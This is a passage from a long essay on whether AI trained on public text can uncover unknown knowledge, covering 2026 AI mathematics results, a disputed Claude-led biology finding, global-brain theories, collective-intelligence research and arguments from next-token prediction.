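In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found answers in existing papers that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers withdrew the claim, but the search was still useful, because papers on such problems are scattered and don't always use the same terms. Bawden's *Forgotten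 and undiscovered knowledge* treats the two kinds of knowledge in its title as separate problems, and these ten answers were forgotten rather than undiscovered.

AI models produced new proofs in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more advances by a model named Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine. The magazine also describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. This resembles Swanson's pattern because it linked two bodies of published work that people had not managed to connect.

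The company behind these successes chose which results to announce. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore set up a test with fixed rules, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Of the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 that he considered both significant and difficult. Five models got one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

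GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one with a proof and one with a counterexample, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, but the whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The score may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a proof in Lean can be far longer than one in prose. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

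The models had no internet access, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that their training data ended before anyone had published a solution to any of the problems. They could have copied an answer only from an old paper that everyone had overlooked, which is less likely for problems that many specialists have studied. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a large release by OpenAI that month, so the two solutions from the fixed-budget run are out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

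These results belong to the middle version of the claim, because the models could check their proofs in Lean. Epoch AI also gave them algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. OpenAI and Anthropic build their leading models to accept images and train them further with reinforcement learning, so the models were not text-only. Images probably helped little with proofs in Lean, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may have helped a lot.

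### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

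*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 63 percent of the 372 are full solutions and another 27 percent solve special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems the model tried. OpenAI did not publish the list of failures. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked for it, and without it nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model still cannot solve.

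Mathematicians have checked the results very unevenly. Leech and colleagues count Lean proofs for 42 percent of the results, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure at the end of November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with Lean code, which would be 34 percent. On either count, most of the results still need human readers to check them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but some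 to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

One of the most prominent results proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The proof had still not passed a check in late November, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying the Financial Times. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof had simplified his own work, but he did not know whether anyone understood it.

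A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's release. The written paper may also differ from the code. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem.

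A full check can be quick when enough people take part. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and he had found it with the help of the company's model Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people confirmed that the code compiled. Two tools showed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof.

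Formal checking can also expose mistakes in older public text. The company Axiom Math used AI to translate a famous theorem about finite groups into Lean. It reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

### When an answer needs an experiment

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for a text-trained system, so these proofs don't show that one will soon find cures in the medical literature. Every theorem follows from axioms already in print, so in a sense public text implies all of mathematics, and the difficulty is finding the proof. Each valid step also preserves truth, so a proof with a million steps is as certain as its premises, and anyone with the text and a computer can check it.

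Medical claims are only probably true, and chaining them makes the conclusion less reliable. If two independent links each have an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 64 percent (0.8²). With five such links, the chance that all are right is about 33 percent (0.8⁵). Even if every link is true, the conclusion may be false. It took a trial to show that fish oil did not help patients with secondary Raynaud's.

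Researchers can test some hypotheses about the world with computer simulations, as Tshitoyan and colleagues did with their thermoelectric candidates. Simulations are useful filters, but they depend on assumptions that earlier experiments had to support, and a material that performs well in simulation may be toxic, unstable or impossible to make.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief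 executive, suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. After the search, researchers had still not established what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had studied the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had not published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it for code and drafts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those findings. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence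 that Anthropic used the group's work.

Both accounts could be true, since two groups can find the same pattern independently. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to inspect records of the training data and the agents' prompts. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the model repeated unpublished knowledge. Even on Anthropic's account, the finding did not come from public text alone, because the agents noticed a pattern that no publication had described in databases of DNA sequences, which are measurements taken from oceans, soil and other habitats.

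## The Internet as a collective intelligence, from 1993

A system trained on public text can draw only on what people have already written. In the 1990s, several researchers suggested that humans and computers connected by the Internet might together become a general intelligence. In the village pump example, such a system would have an advantage over any library because the villager would be part of it and could check the bucket for sand.

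Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems that its members could not solve as well alone. People agree that groups have some of it, but dispute whether better connections could turn it into something that does most kinds of intellectual work.

### Networks as brains

At a NASA symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise (Vinge, 1993, *Technological Singularity*). One was that large computer networks and their users might "wake up". He said he would be surprised if any of the four succeeded before 2005 or after 2030.

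Vinge didn't explain how a network would wake up. He argued more generally that better access to information already makes people more intelligent in some sense, and that building on human minds should be easier than building a mind from nothing. He recommended several projects of this kind, including teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, and thought the Internet was progressing fastest of these. For the Internet itself, he offered only an analogy with the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of the living world as a data processor.

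The American mathematician Ben Goertzel went further and sketched a design. Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* dates Goertzel's proposal for a "WorldWideBrain" to 1996. His essay *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, from about that time, comptares web pages to neurons, or small groups of neurons, and links to the synapses between them. He wanted to use the Web because no single computer of the time was powerful enough. If engineers spent three years wiring together 100,000 of the best chips, and chips doubled in speed every 18 months, the finished machine would match only 25,000 of the chips on sale by then. The Web doesn't fall behind like this, because its users keep replacing their computers.

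Goertzel wrote that connecting programs at random was no more likely to produce a mind than wiring pieces of brain together at random. In his design, WebMind, each page was an active program. A new page would move around the network until it settled among pages with related content. Pages would pass "activation" along their links, and very active ones would look for new links. Pages would be grouped into categories, and those into broader categories, so the network would be organised both by association and by level.

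Unlike the neuron analogy, WebMind was a model that programmers could try to build. Goertzel admitted that nobody had empirically demonstrated the theory of mind behind it. The company he founded to develop the system closed in 2001, and no such mind had appeared by then.

KurzweilAI's *Artificial Intelligence in the World Wide Web* (2001) is more cautious. It calls the Internet the best current metaphor for the brain, because both lack a central processor and keep working when parts fail, but it says the real shortages are in software and data. The SETI@home project had already borrowed three million home computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. They had done work that would have taken one machine 60,000 years, but all of it was filtering. The essay proposed that ordinary web users teach computers common sense by answering simple questions and filling in blanks.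 By then, Cyc's staff had spent nearly 350 person-years writing common-sense facts by hand.

### Heylighen's global brain

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, developed the best-known version of the idea. In an interview with Goertzel published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he defined the global brain as all the people on the planet and the technology that helps them process information. Its function is to suggest a way forward whenever a person or group needs to do something and doesn't know how.

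One mechanism of the Internet's collective intelligence is stigmergy, a term from the study of insects. An ant leaves a scent trail, and other ants follow and reinforce it without any ant giving orders. On Wikipedia, a reader notices a gap in an article and fills it, and the new sentence prompts someone else to add a source. *Solving Pictorial Jigsaw Puzzle by Stigmergy-inspired Internet-based Human Collective Intelligence* (2018) describes a general scheme for such systems by a researcher named Parunak, with four parts: the agents' state, the rules by which they act, the environment's state, and the rules by which the environment changes. On Wikipedia, the articles are the environment, and they hold the results of everyone's work, so contributors can cooperate without talking to each other.

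Another mechanism would let the Web learn from its use. In 1996 Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen published simple rules for this. When a reader goes from page A to page B, the software strengthens the link from A to B and, more weakly, the link from B back to A. If the reader continues to C, it also strengthens a direct link from A to C. Heylighen and Bollen tried the rules on a small network of common English nouns, and useful associations formed. The shortcut from A to C resembles Swanson's discoveries, but the software creates it only after a reader has gone from A to C through B, while Swanson's discoveries were connections that nobody had yet made.

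In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen explains that the brain analogy first led him to think of the Web as a potential global brain. He also proposed software agents that would explore many paths through the Web at once, much as activity spreads through the brain. The link-strengthening rules are a real model, and shopping sites use related methods to recommend books, but the claim about the whole Internet is still an analogy. A system that recommends books is far from a general intelligence, and nobody has shown that combining many such systems would produce one.

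Heylighen and Goertzel disagreed about where the intelligence would be. In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013), Heylighen argues that it will be spread across people and machines rather than held in a single AI. In the interview, he told Goertzel that without the trillions of mostly human-made data on the Internet, an AGI "wouldn't be able to solve many real-life problems". Goertzel replied that a true AGI would question what it had read as well as retrieve it, might form ideas unlike anything in it, and would eventually outgrow the human part of the network.

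Heylighen argued that intelligence needs constant interaction with a complex, changing world, and he wanted that contact to come from people with smartphones and from sensors. A stored copy of the Web's text offers no such contact. If he is right, his argument favours the loose version of the claim, in which the system may ask questions and take measurements, and counts against the strict one, even though it makes human writing the main ingredient.

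Some recent writers think the global brain already partly or wholly exists. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in lectures in Lisbon in 2024, argued that many humans are becoming nodes in such a network. She also warned that separate commercial AI services might organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" that are hard to control. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research believes that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system. This definition is so broad that the collective does not need the Internet, and we can infer little from its existence about what better networks would add.

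### Williams's claim that AGI needs a better collective first

In *Does Creating an Artificial General Intelligence Require General Collective Intelligence* (around 2020), Andy Williams of the Nobeah Foundation in Nairobi argues that people may have to become much better at thinking together before they can reliably build an AGI.

He pictures an AGI as a library of AI programs, each able to carry out some piece of reasoning, together with the ability to choose the best combination for any problem. Choosing the best requires comparisons, and N pieces of reasoning need about N² of them. Williams assumes that people must describe these comparisons by hand, because no software can yet represent meaning completely. If all 7.594 billion people on Earth did nothing else, and each comparison took ten minutes, they could make 7.594 billion in that time. The largest library they could keep up with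 would then have about √7,594,000,000 ≈ 87,000 pieces of reasoning. (Williams gives 870,000, through a slip in the arithmetic.)

He estimates that human-like ability requires far more. He takes the number of concepts to be about 20,000, the number of words in an adult's active vocabulary, and argues that connecting them requires at least the cube of that number, or 8 trillion, pieces of reasoning. Generalisations that each replace many specific steps could reduce the total to about 20,000, but people would first have to produce some 400 million of them.

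Williams proposes a "general collective intelligence" as a remedy. Contributors would describe each idea by what it does, using a common format. Software would search for combinations of ideas that solve new problems, and each contributor would receive a share of the value created. Large problems would be broken into parts small enough for one person, and a solution to one part could be reused elsewhere. He predicts that organising a group this way would exponentially increase its problem-solving ability.

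This model is theoretical. Williams writes that nobody has implemented the space of concepts it depends on, and that nobody can prove its benefits to people who do not already have such a system. He concludes that launching the project would require a general collective intelligence, so he suggests building a small part first and surveying AI experts about its promise. Surveying experts is a poor substitute for measuring whether a group solves more problems.

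The argument is weakest where it assumes that people must model the reasoning by hand. Language models don't need this, just as they didn't need Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia. Correcting the square root makes Williams's limit ten times stricter, but the limit doesn't apply to a system that learns.

### The mathematics of crowds

The usefulness of groups does not depend on any of these proposals. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority vote can be far more reliable than any of the voters. Suppose that 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, that each has a 60 percent chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has probability

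P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. This comes to about 0.979. With three voters it is only 0.648, and as the group grows it approaches certainty. The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

Independence means that one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Real people read the same newspapers, so their mistakes are not fully independent. Suppose that on 70 percent of questions each voter has a 75 percent chance of being right, while on the other 30 percent a misleading article that everyone has read lowers that chance to 25 percent. Each voter is still right 60 percent of the time overall (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). But the majority vote of a large group is almost always right on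 the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right about 70 percent of the time, and adding another million voters would not help. The same problem affects groups of AI models that make similar mistakes.

For numerical estimates, the social scientist Scott Page popularised an identity in his book *The Difference* (2007). If the true value is θ, the n guesses are s₁ to sₙ, and their average is c, then

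(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the guesses, which is their average squared distance from the crowd's average guess. Suppose three people guess that a 30-metre-deep well is 24, 33 and 39 metres deep. Their squared errors are 36, 9 and 81, with an average of 42. Their average guess is 32, and the squared distances from it are 64, 1 and 49, with an average of 38. The crowd's squared error is therefore 42 − 38 = 4, which is lower than the best individual squared error of 9.

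Page's identity is algebraic, so it holds even when guesses aren't independent. But when people share an error, there is little diversity to subtract from the average individual error. If the true value is 30 and the guesses are 39, 40 and 41, the average individual squared error is about 100.7, the diversity is about 0.7, and the crowd's squared error is 100. The crowd still cannot do worse than its average member, but the person who guessed 39 did better than the crowd.

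Letting people see each other's answers can make the answers less diverse without making them better. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions and let some of them see other people's guesses before revising their own. The guesses moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the crowd's accuracy didn't improve much.

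Both results concern groups that combine answers to a question somebody has already asked. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) distinguishes this "wisdom of crowds" from collective intelligence in the narrower sense, in which members interact and adapt to each other. A vote can choose between two explanations of why the pump's seals fail, but somebody has to think of the explanations first. The evidence for that kind of work comes from actual collaborations.

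### Chess, theorems, proteins and an encyclopedia

In 1999 Microsoft arranged a chess game between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and anyone who wanted to vote on the moves against him. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day to choose each move, helped by suggestions from four young advisers and discussion in an online forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had put more effort into the game than into any other.

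Very few of the voters could have challenged Kasparov alone, so the group played far above the level of its average member. This was mainly due to one adviser, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, rather than to the voting. She gathered the best analysis from the forum and from strong players elsewhere, and the crowd chose the move she recommended about forty times in a row. Nobody played a second game with Krush and a few helpers but no crowd, so we can't say how much the other voters added.

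The mathematician Timothy Gowers tried something similar in January 2009, when he invited anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem on his blog. The theorem is a result about unavoidable patterns in large grids. The existing proof used advanced techniques from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary one. In *Massively collaborative mathematics* (2009), he and Michael Nielsen report that 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments in 37 days, by which time the project, which became known as Polymath, had essentially succeeded.

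A later Polymath project shows that a group can improve an existing proof but may be less good at finding new ideas. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. Polymath participants divided up his argument and improved its parts, lowering the bound to 4,680. Then James Maynard, also working mostly alone, found a different method that gave 600, and a further joint effort reduced this to 246. The group was very good at improving an argument whose parts people could work on separately, but the two largest conceptual advances came from individuals, who also built on published work. Several other Polymath projects stalled.

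In Foldit, an online game from the University of Washington, players try to work out how a protein folds. They twist a model of the molecule, and the program scores each shape by its estimated energy. In *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (2010), Seth Cooper and colleagues tested players on ten structures they could not look up. The players did clearly better than the laboratory's own software on five, about as well on three and worse on two. In 2011, players modeled an enzyme from a monkey virus within three weeks. The model was good enough for researchers to solve the enzyme's structure, which they had failed to do for more than a decade.

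Most of the best Foldit players had little training in biochemistry. They didn't need much, because they could see from the score at once whether a change had helped, and they could build on other players' good partial answers. Lean helps mathematicians and AI models in a similar way, but few practical problems come with such a score. Crowds can also lose their advantage, as happened with Foldit's own problem when DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold became able to predict many protein structures without players.

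Wikipedia is by far the largest of these collaborations. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to compare 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and the Encyclopaedia Britannica without telling them which was which. They found 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. Britannica disputed the method, but the result was striking for an encyclopedia that anyone could edit. Wikipedia is weaker evidence about solving problems, because its rules forbid original research. Its contributors gather and check conclusions that others have already published.

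Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues counted how often readers saw each word in Wikipedia, and found that one editor in a thousand was responsible for about 44 percent of the words viewed (*Creating, destroying, and restoring value in Wikipedia*, 2007).

### A general ability of groups

These cases are hard to compare because each involved a different group and a different task. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 699 people working in groups of two to five. The tasks included brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources.

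Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for about 43 percent of the differences in performance in their first study and 44 percent in the second. It also predicted how well groups did on a separate task, such as playing draughts against a computer. Members' average intelligence correlated only weakly with c (0.15), and skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes correlated somewhat more strongly (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower scores.

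Later researchers challenged both the factor and its explanation. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) re-examined the data in *The structure of group task performance* and found little support for a general factor. They pointed out that some groups may not have tried very hard, which would lower their scores on every task. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in three studies and found that individual intelligence explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups. Turn-taking and the number of women, which Woolley's team had linked to c, had no clear effect.

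Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, answered with a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). It combined data on 1,356 groups from 22 studies and again found a general factor. How members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skills did. This makes it more likely that c exists, and Cui and Yasseri describe the evidence for it as converging, but how much individual intelligence contributes is still disputed. Studies of small groups working together for a few hours are also poor evidence about millions of people connected for years.

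### Whether more connections would be enough

Difficulty communicating is one reason the ability of small groups may not scale up to large ones. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 people have 45 and 1,000 people have 499,500. Speech is also far slower than communication within a brain or a computer. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that it conveys about 39 bits per second across 17 languages.

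The proponents' best reply is stigmergy, in which people coordinate through the work they share. A Wikipedia editor, for example, can read one article instead of consulting the thousands of people who shaped it. This works well when the shared page shows what remains to be done, but less well when the work needs an idea that would make everyone start again.

Not every task can be divided, either. If a fraction p of a job can be shared equally among n workers and the rest must be done in sequence, n workers can finish it at most 1/((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast as one. When 90 percent can be shared, even a million workers are less than ten times as fast. Combining knowledge can be especially hard to divide. In experiments on "hidden profiles", psychologists give each member of a group some facts that the others lack, so that the right decision becomes clear only if the members pool them. Li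 Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod reviewed 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with scattered facts spent too much of their discussion on what everyone already knew, and were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had the full information.

This is a serious problem for the global brain, because undiscovered public knowledge is a hidden profile spread across a whole library. One person may know the pump manual and another the geological survey, but connecting them over the Internet does not make either of them mention sand. Heylighen would answer that better algorithms could bring them together. In the interview he accepted that the global brain's coordination was still "far from optimal", and complained that companies such as Google and Amazon keep their ranking methods secret, which makes the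 methods harder for anyone else to improve.

The members of a global network also have no common goal. Companies compete, and some people spread falsehoods on purpose. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* argues that selfish individuals can still organise themselves into a cooperative system through selection. Markets are an example, but such cooperation doesn't guarantee that the group works on the right problem. A market can supply a village with cheap seals for years without any buyer or seller trying to find out why the seals fail.

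The dependence on a few experts is harder to interpret. Krush, the leading Polymath mathematicians and the most active Wikipedia editors did a very large share of the work, which suggests that a small team might have done nearly as well. But finding the right few people is arguably part of the crowd's intelligence. Nobody would have picked Krush, who was 15, to lead the team against Kasparov, or guessed which Foldit players would be gifted. This argument is good for open competitions with quick feedback, but in other settings a group may not recognise its best member.

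In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered networks as one of several paths to superintelligence. He thought that better networks and organisations might eventually produce a weak form of collective superintelligence, but that they would more likely just improve humanity's ability to solve problems gradually. He found Vinge's suggestion that a network might wake up implausible if it meant an accidental awakening, because engineers find it hard to build machine intelligence even on purpose. He thought it more likely that many people would improve the Internet's search tools, data formats and software agents for years, until some last ingredient made the whole intelligent. He observed that this would by then be much the same as the ordinary attempt to build an AGI.

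His assessment fits the evidence so far. Human groups on the Internet have solved hard problems when they could divide the work, check the results or find the right expert. None has shown the broad ability that the global brain would need. The general systems that did emerge were language models, which companies trained on text written by Internet users.

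## Learning by predicting web text, from 2001

While the global-brain theorists hoped the Web itself might become intelligent, researchers in language processing wanted it as a very large sample of how people write. Their work led to today's language models and to an argument that text alone could be enough for general intelligence, because no system could predict everything people write without knowing most of what people know.

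### From counting words to GPT-3

In 2001 hundreds of billions of words were already online, but researchers still trained and tested most language programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, used far more to train programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Nobody has to label examples for this task by hand, because the writer of any carefully edited sentence has already picked the right word. The programs became more accurate as they trained on more text (Data Skeptic, *Very Large Corpora and Zipf's Law*).

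In 2006, Google released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web pages. The pages were full of misspellings and broken sentences, but the collection was a million times larger than the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira thought its size outweighed its errors (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, 2009). In their experience, simple models with a lot of data did better than elaborate models with less data.

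They also estimated the cost of writing knowledge by hand. A project that encoded a chemistry textbook in formal logic had spent $10,000 per page. At that rate, encoding the trillion pages then on the Web would have cost $10 quadrillion. Statistics could resolve some ambiguities more cheaply. In a column of stock-market symbols, "HP" means the drilling company Helmerich & Payne, while in most other places it probably means Hewlett-Packard. A program can learn the difference by comparing many tables. Halevy and colleagues also mention a system that combined "kale is high in calcium" with "calcium helps prevent osteoporosis", which follows Swanson's pattern.

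But a program that only counts sequences is of little use for sensible sentences that nobody has written before. A trillion words contain at most a trillion five-word sequences, while Weaver's small vocabulary of 2,000 words allows 32 quadrillion, though most of these are nonsense. Neural networks handle new sentences better because they represent similar words by similar lists of numbers, as Word2vec does, so what they learn about one word partly applies to others.

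In 2019 OpenAI trained a neural network called GPT-2 to predict the next token in text from about eight million web pages. It could, to some extent, answer questions, summarise and translate, though OpenAI had not trained it specifically for those tasks. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Researchers had dropped Halevy and colleagues' preference for simple models but kept their preference for more data.

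### What perfect prediction would require

The argument from prediction begins with the penalty described earlier, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual next token. The average penalty over a body of text is the model's loss. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next, given everything before it, and let q(x) be the model's estimate. Then

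expected loss = −Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q),

where

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) and D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the same measure of uncertainty as before but with natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms. No model can reduce it, because it depends only on the text. D(p‖q) is the divergence of the model from the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Training can therefore lower the expected loss only by lowering the divergence.

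Suppose the Web contained thousands of reports of someone heating solder, and 80 percent ended with "melted" and 20 percent with "solid". A model that ignores the rest of each report does best by giving those words probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, and its average loss on the last word is 0.50. But each report states the alloy and the temperature, which together determine the outcome with 99 percent certainty, so the entropy given those details is 0.06. The other 0.44 is divergence, and the model can remove it only by learning which alloys melt at which temperatures.

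Memorising the reports would not be enough, because new ones will combine alloys and temperatures in new ways. The model needs something that works like a chart of melting points, even if no page on the Web contains one. Similarly, a model that perfectly predicted every published experiment would have to capture whatever produced the results, including the materials, the instruments and the experimenters' mistakes.

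Perfect prediction requires the right output for every input that could occur in the text, and there may be many ways to achieve that. The model doesn't have to contain a copy of the world, just as a tide table can predict high water without simulating the sea.

*Building AGI Using Language Models* argues that a model that has mastered grammar improves next by staying on topic and then by being logically consistent. After that, only a better model of the world can lower the loss further. The essay acknowledges that the loss may never get close enough to the entropy of text, but considers it likely to do so given how steadily larger models had improved. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how close is close enough.

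A predictor would still have to turn its predictions into solutions. The essay proposes prompting the model to list possible actions and predict what would follow from each, then searching the chains of events for the best plan. This works only if the predictions are very reliable, because one error can undermine a long chain of events, just as it can a long chain of medical claims. According to the essay, GPT-3 was not good enough at this.

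### From text to the world

In 2022, writers on online AI forums turned the argument into a chain of premises. Language is a model of reality, in that people write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. GPT-3 is a model of language. If X models Y and Y models Z, then X models Z, so GPT-3 models the world. Supporters concluded that a model that predicted text perfectly would be generally intelligent, probably far beyond any human.

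The premise about language is true only in a loose sense. How often people write something depends on what they find worth mentioning as well as on what is true. For example, "black sheep" is a common English phrase, but people seldom write that a sheep is white. The Web also contains fiction, advertising and lies. These problems don't rule out learning from Web text, because predicting it well requires telling these kinds of writing apart. A model should give dragons a higher probability in a fantasy novel than in a zoology journal, and tables of measurements look different from both.

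A more serious difficulty is that training rewards a plausible continuation, whether or not it is true. If a base model trained on medical textbooks receives the opening of a chapter on curing Alzheimer's disease, it should continue with what people have written about the subject. A cure would be a poor prediction, because the people who write such chapters don't have one. Even if the model's internal numbers somehow implied a cure, someone would need a way to extract it.

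Transitivity fails as a general rule, because a model of something usually captures only part of it. Suppose a farmer's diary records each day as "wet" or "dry". A program might learn from it how often the farmer skips a Sunday, and this would be a partial model of the diary but not of the weather. A perfect model of the diary would do better, but it still couldn't recover how many millimetres of rain fell. The general form of this limit is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If a model M gets all its information about the world W through a text T, then

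I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T),

where I measures how much information one thing carries about another. Training can preserve what the text reveals about the world or lose some of it, but it can't add to it.

The argument still supports a weaker claim, that a perfect predictor would preserve every pattern in the text that helps with prediction. That is still a lot, including patterns no reader has noticed, which is why the argument fits so well with undiscovered public knowledge.

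Supporters of the argument concede that the text may fit more than one possible world, with differences that nobody has written about. For instance, if nobody has published how long a certain pump seal lasts in sandy water, a world in which it lasts two weeks and one in which it lasts two years may fit all public text equally well. A perfect predictor would then give some probability to each, which would be correct given the evidence but wouldn't tell the villagers when to expect the next failure.

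They also concede that people have never written down most tacit knowledge, though they suspect that people do communicate most purely intellectual work in words. Two other objections don't concern prediction. One is that a system trained on words may be unable to know what they refer to. The other, from the journalist Timothy Lee, is that having more data is not the same as having more knowledge.

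Some of these writers call a language model a simulator. On this view, it resembles a law of physics more than a person. It takes the text so far and produces the next piece, and depending on how the text begins, the result may read like the work of a careful engineer or a crank. This would explain why a base model doesn't always show its full ability. A badly spelled forum question about a pump might get the sort of reply such questions usually get, even if the model could have written a better one. Developers train the model further on rated answers partly to prevent this.

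### Why its authors are not a ceiling

AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues that a model trained on human writing need not be limited to the ability of its most capable author, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. The writer admits to having been confused about this for a long time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The person who wrote it only had to multiply, but a model that sees "8633" and has to predict "89" must find the factors, which is much harder. A scientist writing the results section of a paper only has to report what happened, while a model has to work it out from the description of the experiment. A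 good predictor also needs to anticipate writers' mistakes, and it helps to know both the right answer and how the writer goes wrong.

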